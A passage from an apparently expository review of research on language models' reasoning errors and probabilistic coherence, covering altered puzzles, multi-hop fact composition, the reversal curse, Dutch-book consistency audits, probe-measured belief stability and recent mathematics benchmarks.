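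Some models also scored lower when problems were changed without adding reasoning steps. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of one set of word problems within five attempts, but only 50% when 60 irrelevant sentences were mixed in. In another task, when random 20-character strings replaced the letters in the deepest formulas, o1's score fell from 75% to 62%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed at 82%. Each of these scores comes from a small number of problems.

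Malek and colleagues also took 97 famous puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, so the difference between their counts must start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them become maroon.

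To test whether memory of the originals caused the errors, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who change teams. The table gives scores for all 97 puzzles, then for these 64.

| Model | Original (97) | Altered (97) | Original (64) | Altered (64) | Altered and retold (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
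| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |

On the full set, every model did worse on the easy version than on the hard one. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 altered puzzles wrong, and 30 of those answers contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. In 20 of them, the solution was almost identical to the original solution.

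All nine models in the retelling test did better on the retold version, so part of the difficulty came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. But o3 gained only 5 points, or about three puzzles, and showed no gap between original and altered versions on this smaller set. The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may make fewer such errors.

### From muddy children to gymnasts

Resemblance to a known puzzle can also help. In the Muddy Children puzzle, each child sees every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child has a muddy forehead, then asks repeatedly who knows whether their own is muddy. If there is only one muddy child, she sees no mud and knows immediately. If there are two, each sees one muddy child, and when that child doesn't know in the first round, each concludes that her own forehead is muddy too.

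Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, had models play one of ten children, then made the puzzle less familiar in two stages. The first stage replaced the children with gymnasts who each knew whether the others had reached an Olympic final. The model's gymnast had a famous name, chosen so that the right answer would conflict with common knowledge. For example, the right answer might be that a celebrated gymnast had failed to qualify. In the second stage, each gymnast knew the results of only some of the others, and the coach announced the largest possible number of finalists instead of the smallest.

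Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.6% of the original puzzles correctly, 96.7% after the change of story and 66.8% after the second change. Accuracy fell most sharply at this last stage for all the models Gabay and colleagues analysed. They also read 100 of Gemini's written solutions at each stage. The problem was treated as a version of a known puzzle in 62% of the solutions to the original puzzles, 54% after the change of story and 15% after the second change.

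Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly succeed by reducing a problem to one they know, and struggle when they have to reason about what each person knows. The first two scores show that Gemini could recognize the puzzle under a new story. The last drop is harder to interpret because the final version also requires more reasoning. In the original puzzle, a child who sees the other nine has only two possibilities to consider, a muddy forehead or a clean one. In the paper's example of the final version, the gymnast knows that two others did not qualify and that at most two of the ten did. Before she uses anyone's answers, that leaves 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 possible lists of finalists. A fair test of familiarity would need an unfamiliar puzzle with as few possibilities as the original.

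### Known facts that models do not combine

In the experiments so far, the prompt contained all the premises, but a model may also have to combine facts it learned in training to answer a question such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" This is a *two-hop* question, and Steven Spielberg is its *bridge*, the intermediate answer that links the two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reported that models fine-tuned on two invented facts could not combine them without a chain of thought, but sometimes succeeded when one fact was real.

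In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models combine facts recalled from memory and facts stated in the prompt. They tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, and used only questions for which the model knew every fact. From memory, the models correctly answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions and at most 12% of those that needed four or more facts. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains mixed in, they correctly answered 100% of two-hop questions and at least 94% of three-hop ones.

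These errors don't always increase with the number of hops either. Given a list of the links in a network of 50 to 60 points, the same models could name a point exactly two links from a given one only 9–40% of the time. Each step in the chains has one right continuation, whereas a point in the network has about three links, and the model must also check that its choice isn't directly linked to the start.

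Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, compared questions about historical dates that all needed four known facts. Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of the questions that required stepping forward in time and 92.9% of those that required ranking events. There were only 13 questions of the first kind and 14 of the second, but the gap is too large to be chance. Models failed three to five times less often when they could write a chain of thought.

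Smaller models may fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters from scratch. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and then asked a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of other text. Allen-Zhu tested these models before any further training for conversation or reasoning, and recommends including reasoning examples early in training. Models seem to have to learn to combine premises.

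The contrast between memory and prompt resembles fragmented belief, since a model may have both facts without being able to use them together. Fragmentation does not explain why a model would fail to combine them, but experiments on the layers of a transformer suggest a reason.

### How the second fact gets lost

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions that left out 5% of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact had appeared in a two-hop question during training. When the second fact was one of the omitted 5%, the model did no better than chance, although it had learned the fact itself.

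With the *Jaws* question as an illustration, the process they describe runs as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 5, the network looks up the director of *Jaws* and builds an internal representation of Spielberg.
2. In layers 6 to 8, it combines this representation with "birth year" to get 1946.
3. When the question is simply "In what year was Spielberg born?", the lower layers look up 1946 themselves. The upper layers only have to turn it into the output.

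Training on the single fact therefore stores it in the lower layers. The two-hop question needs the fact in the upper layers, because the network does not identify Spielberg until layer 5, after the layers that store the fact have run.

Two experiments support this account. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the reserved facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, and the model then did much better on the questions it had failed. They also built a *looped* model that runs the same four layers twice, so any fact stored in those layers is available for both hops. This model correctly answered 97% of questions whose second fact was reserved and 84% of those where both facts were. With natural-language facts and a more modern design, the scores were 74% and 62%.

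Looping alone may not be enough if the bridge appeared in no two-hop training example. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a looped transformer answered almost none of the test questions with such bridges. Two variants that passed the bridge to the second loop as if it were an input word answered nearly all of them when their training rewarded only the final answer. A written chain of thought does something similar, since the lower layers can look up the birth year once the model has written "Spielberg".

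These models are small and the facts are invented. But *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes the same pattern with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" The model rarely combined facts about people who had not appeared in two-hop training, even when it answered both single questions correctly. This could explain why large models answer some two-hop questions from memory and miss others, since some facts will have appeared in many more combinations in their training data.

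### Edited facts without their consequences

Someone who learns that a friend has become a citizen of Japan should also revise her view of who is head of state of the friend's country. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested whether models make this kind of inference by fine-tuning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on changed facts. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of the questions about their consequences. They had correctly answered 51–54% of the same kind of question when reasoning from their original facts.

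Some answers still fitted the old country, so the model's answers contained a hidden contradiction. In 25–56% of errors, the model gave the bridge instead of the final answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found the same type of error without any editing, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

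Earlier repairs were based on the assumption that the model needed practice in reasoning. Shi argues that the reasoning works but the new fact is in the wrong form. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" after certain words, but it barely changes the representation of "her country" in the layers that carry out the second hop.

To check this, Shi replaced that representation with the one the original model forms when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This change alone raised accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B from at most 28% to about 55%. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. A training method that directly targets the representation raised accuracy on consequences to 62–71%, higher than the models' accuracy with their original facts.

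Editing also damaged other knowledge. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other people. With Shi's method, it correctly answered 66%.

### Learned relations in reverse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, a failure on an even shorter inference. In their best-known example, repeated in *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), models trained only on the statement that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer cannot name her son. Not every sentence can be reversed, since "Every oak is a tree" does not imply that every tree is an oak. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a failed reversal as an error only if the reversed question asks about a proper inverse relation, such as mother and child.

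*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to separate word order from meaning. It concluded that models understand inverse relations but fail at reversals because they have seen the names in only one order. The failure nearly disappears when the training data contains both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues also changed the training data, and a model with 1 billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals to 50%.

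A better score does not show that the model has inferred one statement from the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had repaired the failure and found little evidence that they stored a single fact usable in both directions. It looked more like the models stored each direction separately. If so, they believe both statements but still do not infer one from the other.

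### Believable conclusions

The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises, because things other than flowers also need water. People tend to accept such arguments and to reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, which psychologists call a *content effect*. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarizes the evidence that language models show this effect too. Lampinen and colleagues found it in 2024 for *syllogisms*, arguments of this kind with "all", "some" or "no", and a 2025 study extended the finding to many rules about "if", "or" and "not".

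A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, asked teams to build systems that judge syllogisms by form alone. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule, where CE is the size of the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

A system that ignores believability has a CE of 0, so its score equals its accuracy. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in which a language model translates the sentences into formulas and a theorem prover, which has no knowledge of the world, judges whether the inference is valid. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues, who found that language models learn a way of reasoning that is independent of content but entangled with their knowledge of the world.

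The effect may be weaker in stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the gymnast puzzle fell by only one point when the right answers conflicted with facts about famous people, although that test did not involve judging whether an argument was valid.

### Familiar forms, missing computation or misreading

The retold puzzles are the best test of whether models rely on familiar forms. An altered puzzle and its retold version need the same reasoning, and the reasoning models could write out their steps for both. A lack of computation would have affected both versions equally, but every model did better on the retold one. In the "if" test, too, Llama-3.1-8B could do three steps in one pass with the old wording, so limits on a single pass don't explain its errors on one step with the new wording.

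Misreading is harder to rule out, since a hurried reader could mistake the altered chameleon puzzle for the original. But o1 used the new numbers and still followed the original solution's method, calculating a remainder on division by 3. It correctly answered yes but did not use the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Asking models to restate each puzzle before solving it would test this more widely. If they restated it correctly and then gave the original's answer, misreading would not be the cause.

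Missing computation best explains the errors models make when combining stored facts. Models answer two-hop questions perfectly when the facts are in the prompt, so they must understand such questions. Shi's replacement experiment is the most informative here because it left the question and the number of layers unchanged. The second hop often worked once it had the right input, so the forward pass had enough layers for those questions. It lacked a usable form of the first answer or, in Zhang and colleagues' model, a copy of the second fact in the upper layers. Familiarity still matters indirectly, because training on combinations of facts determines which facts the upper layers can use.

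Content effects are the errors most likely to come from misreading the question, because a model may answer whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows. An experimenter could explain the difference and then ask both questions about the same argument. If the model still gave the same answer to both, the entanglement that Kim and colleagues describe would be a more likely cause than confusion about the wording.

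None of the three explanations accounts well for the 41% of retold puzzles that o1 still got wrong. The puzzles' wording was new, their answers were supposed to be obvious, and o1 could write as many steps as it needed. Perhaps models treat puzzles as difficult because published puzzles usually are.

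## Audits of whether a model's answers fit together

The experiments so far compared a model's answers with an answer key. Many questions, such as forecasts of future events, have no key. An experimenter can still find errors by asking several logically related questions and checking whether the answers could all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. It should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since a team must do that to win. If it says 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the experimenter doesn't know which.

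Experimenters usually ask each question in a separate session, so the model can't see its earlier answers and adjust the next one to match. People often use these models in a similar way, with different users asking related questions at different times.

Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, turning the board around doesn't change the game. Leela rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and its ratings before and after the turn differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random cases. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures on the various checks by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

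### Early checks on language models

Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to judge probabilities for pairs of events. The probability of A plus the probability of "B without A" should equal the probability of "A or B". The models' answers broke such rules in the same pattern as people's answers do. Zhu and Griffiths think the most likely reason is that each judgment is shifted towards a middle value. Suppose the right values for A, "B without A" and "A or B" are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and each moves a fifth of the way to 0.5. The first two become 0.18 each and add up to 0.36, but the third becomes 0.26.

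Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, used GPT-4o to generate 517 uncertain claims, each with a negated, a narrower and a broader version, and checked them by hand. They tested GPT-4o on 100 of them. Its credences in a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases, and in 56% when it could reason step by step first. It rated the narrower version as less likely only 66% of the time, but this figure understates its coherence, because Freedman and Toni count ties as failures even though equal credences in the two versions are coherent.

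Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to questions from prediction markets and news articles. They scored each failure by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a bookmaker who used the model's probabilities, with a pricing rule that made errors near 0 and 1 more profitable for the trader. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, are both off by 0.1, but the second gives the trader nearly six times as much profit.

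Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks, the forecasts became no more accurate and did no better on the other checks. The correlation probably arises because stronger models are better at both, not because one causes the other.

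### Dutch books against fifteen models

Each of these checks tests one rule. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether a single probability distribution could fit all of a model's answers to a set of questions. It used 100 *stock-days*, each pairing one stock with one date between August and December 2025. For each stock-day, the model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and had to forecast the next day's return.

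Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's possible returns into four ranges, measured in units of its recent standard deviation: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "the return is in the second or third range", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked the model for the probability of each event in a separate session.

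They then looked for the Dutch book with the largest guaranteed profit. A trader chooses a stake bᵢ for each event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. If pᵢ is the model's probability, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 when event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed profit is

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1.

There are only four outcomes, one for each range, so for any choice of stakes one can calculate the profit in each outcome and take the lowest. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the stakes that maximize this lowest profit.

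In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the second range, 0.3833 to the third and 0.8167 to "second or third". The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a share in each of the two ranges and sell a third of a share in the combined event. The payouts cancel in every outcome, leaving a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model ran from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would lose 0.25, because a trader could sell it the four separate ranges for a total of 2 and pay out only 1. GPT-OSS-120B's losses were small but real, since rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the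 0.002.

Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because hardly anyone can predict the next day's return. If returns followed a bell curve with the standard deviation shown, a forecaster who knew nothing else would score about 0.205. On a subject where knowledge helps more, accuracy might vary as much as coherence does. Even within this narrow range, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

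The next experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about combinations, such as both of two stocks falling, increased its losses. Adding questions can never lower the largest guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that had few logical links with sets of eight that had many. Losses were 0.001 higher on the more closely linked sets for questions about two stocks, and 0.002 higher for questions about two days. These differences are small, but the model's average loss on the original questions was only 0.002.

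Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a line to each question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of these remarks increased the losses, some by about a factor of ten. Chance variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five repetitions.

When all 14 questions were in one prompt, the model's losses nearly disappeared. It could evidently work out how the probabilities should fit together, but didn't when the prompt contained only one question. This resembles the fragmentation theory, which holds that a person uses different beliefs on different occasions. Coherence within one prompt may also come just from checking that the probabilities add up correctly, without any stable opinion about the stock.

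### How a coherent model can be wrong

A Dutch book exploits inconsistency among a model's credences, so it can't reveal credences that are consistent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.4 in tails for a fair coin, which are both wrong but add up to 1.

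A model can also look coherent because the questions it was asked didn't expose its incoherence. If an experimenter asks the model that answers 0.5 to everything only whether the return will be inside the first range and whether it will be outside it, the answers add up to 1. Asking about three of the ranges makes a Dutch book possible, because a trader can sell the model bets on all three for a total of 1.5 and pay out at most 1. A low measured loss is only a lower limit on a model's incoherence, because more questions could reveal more of it.

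### Negated and reworded questions

A model can give contradictory answers about a statement and its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. One group of texts paired a premise with a hypothesis, and the labels were that the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked whether it was the right one and, separately, whether it was not.

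For a statement and its negation, Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave probabilities whose sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, the average difference was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities. When Li and colleagues instead used the probability that its first word would be "yes", the difference was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Good models usually notice an explicit contradiction when a statement and its negation appear in the same prompt, but they can't notice it when the two appear in separate sessions.

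Dragonevskiy tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on invented situations and on real facts about capitals, ages, mountains and rivers. He asked each question in two ways, in Russian with a yes-or-no answer and in English with "true" or "false", and used the probabilities of the first word of the answer. The table shows the median guaranteed profit on negations and the average profit from betting on the difference between the two wordings. The highest possible value is 0.5.

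| Model | Negation, Russian | Negation, English | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

Dragonevskiy had planned to give up the project if the median profit over all his main tests was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. He found the losses in the table only afterwards, when he looked at each kind of question separately. The losses depend heavily on the topic. The 7-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing on capitals and ages, but its median loss was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. Because these losses are so close to 0.5, the model must have contradicted itself almost completely on a typical pair from those two topics.

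Such results can also come from a flaw in how the answers are elicited. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one answer option was a letter that also begins the Russian word for "true". This reversed some of the answers, and he had to discard the run.

### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to avoid these losses. A control group of models learned only to answer factual questions. The other group also received a penalty equal to the profit the best possible trader could make on negations and on the two wordings. In four runs, the median loss on new negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

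Two of the four runs collapsed: the models became coherent but could no longer judge chains of comparisons (such as whether A is taller than C, given that A is taller than B and B is taller than C) better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, every credence was close to 0.5. In the other, the credences were extreme and agreed with one another but were unrelated to the truth. A trader who bets only on negations and rewordings can't exploit either form.

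In the next experiment, he added a penalty for inaccurate credences in statements known to be true or false, and kept the best version from each run. The table gives averages over ten runs for each group.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, bettor and accuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Loss between wordings | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
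| Loss on transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs now met his standard for stability. Without the bettor, the accuracy penalty still reduced the loss on negations to 0.118, but it did not reduce the loss between wordings. So the better agreement between wordings came from the bettor, but the accuracy penalty alone produced at least half of the improvement on negations.

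These results come from a single-author preprint that has had no outside review. Dragonevskiy set his criteria before each experiment but kept them in his own files, so nobody else can confirm when he set them. He reports several failures by those criteria, which makes the positive results somewhat more believable.

### Did coherence spread to harder patterns?

Dragonevskiy predicted that a model trained against bets on two statements would become coherent on new pairs but not on patterns that need three statements. One such pattern is transitivity: if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. Training never included transitivity, but the trained model's average loss on it over ten runs was still lower than the original model's, and Dragonevskiy acknowledges that his prediction was wrong in this case.

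But the improvement over the original model was tiny, from 0.0036 to 0.0015. Most of the difference from the control group arose because training on facts alone made transitivity worse.

He sees support for the prediction in another three-statement pattern, which links "p and q" to p and q. In the first experiment, training against the bettor barely changed losses on this pattern, which went from 0.070 to 0.069. But the control group's losses rose to 0.118. On transitivity, losses rose from 0.004 to 0.020 in the control group and to only 0.006 in the group trained against the bettor. So in that experiment, training against the bettor prevented damage on both patterns but improved neither. The larger experiment's results cover only transitivity, so they can't show whether the two patterns differ.

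The prediction also doesn't follow from the theorems on bounded traders. They show that coherence on pairs doesn't guarantee coherence on triples, but a model could still become coherent on triples by learning something general about "higher than".

At 7 billion parameters, the same training removed the measured losses on negations, but one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Changing the strength of either penalty prevented this in four further runs. A more serious problem is that the 7-billion model was already close to certain about almost everything before this training. A model that answers yes to every statement with near certainty has almost no loss on transitivity or on "p and q", because its answers could all be true together. The 7-billion model's low overall loss therefore partly reflects overconfidence. SmolLM3-3B was much less certain about invented things than about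 real ones, so not all small models have this fault.

### Credences read from inside the model

Another way to measure credence is to examine a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes a sentence, instead of its answers. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad did this for 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a *probe*, a small program that uses the activations for a statement to estimate the probabilities that the statement is true, false or neither. If "true" is the most likely of the three, they count the statement as one of the model's beliefs.

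They then measured how stable each belief is given other statements. For each belief P, they ran the probe on "Given x, P" for every other statement x that the model does not reject. The stability of P is the share of these statements for which the probability of P stays above the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. If P stays above this threshold for 880 of 1,000 statements, its stability is 0.88. The epistemic stability index for proofs instead compares a model's verdicts on the same step in different tasks.

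A typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Dies and colleagues weight every x equally, but many x must be irrelevant, since one city's location usually has no bearing on another's. Low stability may therefore often mean that unrelated text affects the model, as the remark about coffee did, rather than that its beliefs conflict.

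They also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" were coherent. At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent, but typical distances from coherence were small, at 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. A probe's estimates almost never satisfy several exact conditions at once, so the distances are more informative than the percentage of exactly coherent pairs.

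Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs of similar probability but different stability, then having a simulated user disagree three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clear in only 11 of them. Movement includes becoming more confident, so a belief can move without the model agreeing with the user. A false belief can also be highly stable. The probe learned from sentences labelled true or false, so its estimates may partly reflect that training, although Dies and colleagues got similar results with one other type of probe.

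### Should language models be coherent?

Holding contradictory beliefs is irrational, but only something that has beliefs can be irrational in this way. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that whether a language model meets this condition depends on its training.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text. At that stage, an internal state that improves the predictions is not defective, even if it represents the world wrongly. They conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if it has a detailed picture of the world. There is also no reason to demand coherence from it, because the text it must predict is full of contradictions.

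Developers usually train the model further on human ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward true answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can be beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a model whose internal states are meant to be true should avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could hold for a model that learns through a camera, or from text chosen because it is true.

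For credences, these audits rely on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.6 in "not p". Its squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if p is true and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if p is false. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, the totals are lower in both cases, at 0.405 if p is true and 0.605 if p is false.

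The theorem guarantees a better total score, but the credence in an individual statement can still become less accurate. For example, if p is true, lowering the credence in p from 0.7 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse. This is one reason adjusting forecasts for consistency, as Paleka and colleagues did, does not necessarily improve the accuracy of the original forecast.

Hofweber and colleagues raise several difficulties for their own view. One is that human raters reward what they believe to be true, so training on their ratings may connect a model only to people's opinions. They reply that people face a similar problem with perception, which shows us only how things appear. They also admit that a model trained for truthfulness still has its earlier task of predicting text, some of which is contradictory. When the model contradicts itself, we can't easily say whether it is being irrational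 or doing that earlier task well.

An example from Dragonevskiy shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose half the writers of the training text assert p and the other half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. The best predictor of this text will have a credence in p of perhaps 0.7 when a question is in the first group's style and perhaps 0.3 when it is in the second's. A trader who buys a share in p at 0.3 and sells one at 0.7 makes 0.4 for certain. The difference is reasonable as a prediction of the text, but the style of a user's question is no evidence about whether p is true.

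One could separate the two aims by training a model on text with a known amount of contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues report doing this in a companion study and finding that the model's probabilities were more incoherent when its training text was. They think this largely supports the view that norms of rationality affect models. It seems at least as easy to explain the result as the model learning to predict its text.

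It is also hard in practice to say what a model's credences are. Hofweber and colleagues define credence as the probability that the model answers yes, divided by the probability that it answers either yes or no, counting synonyms of each. This is close to the first-word method, which gave Qwen3.8-27B an average error of 0.293 on negations, against 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out. If the first-word probabilities are its credences, the model is far more incoherent than its written answers suggest. As they point out, the definition also can't describe a model that lies, because it treats the model's answers as what it believes.

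Finally, a model may be unable to satisfy a norm even if the norm applies to it. Joyce's theorem guarantees that better credences exist, but the model still has to find them, and checking a large set of credences for coherence is NP-complete. People face the same limit. It seems more reasonable to expect a truthful model to correct the incoherence it can find, such as conflicting answers to a question and its negation, than to expect all its credences to be coherent.

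## Results from research mathematics

Nobody expects a limited reasoner to recognize every deep theorem that follows from the axioms it accepts. In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. They still miss others, but researchers can now measure the resources needed to find some theorems and test whether a model can predict which ones it will miss.

### Hard problems with known answers

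*FrontierMath* is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test models. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems to which mathematicians already know the answers. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

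The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Models may therefore have lost points for correct answers in 2025, but errors on that scale could explain less than half of the increase.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 grades final answers and doesn't require proofs. According to systems-analysis.ru, most FrontierMath problems have an answer that can be checked objectively. A model can find such an answer by working out small cases and extrapolating the pattern, much as a logical inductor would, even if it can't prove the answer is correct.

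### Open problems on a budget of $300

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and a website run by Thomas Bloom lists 652 that are still unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test made from 68 of these unsolved problems, which Bloom chose as especially significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each problem, without internet access, and has to stop after spending $300 on computing or working for 72 hours.

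A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and found three more solutions. The table covers all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
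| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest is only 7. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there are large sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

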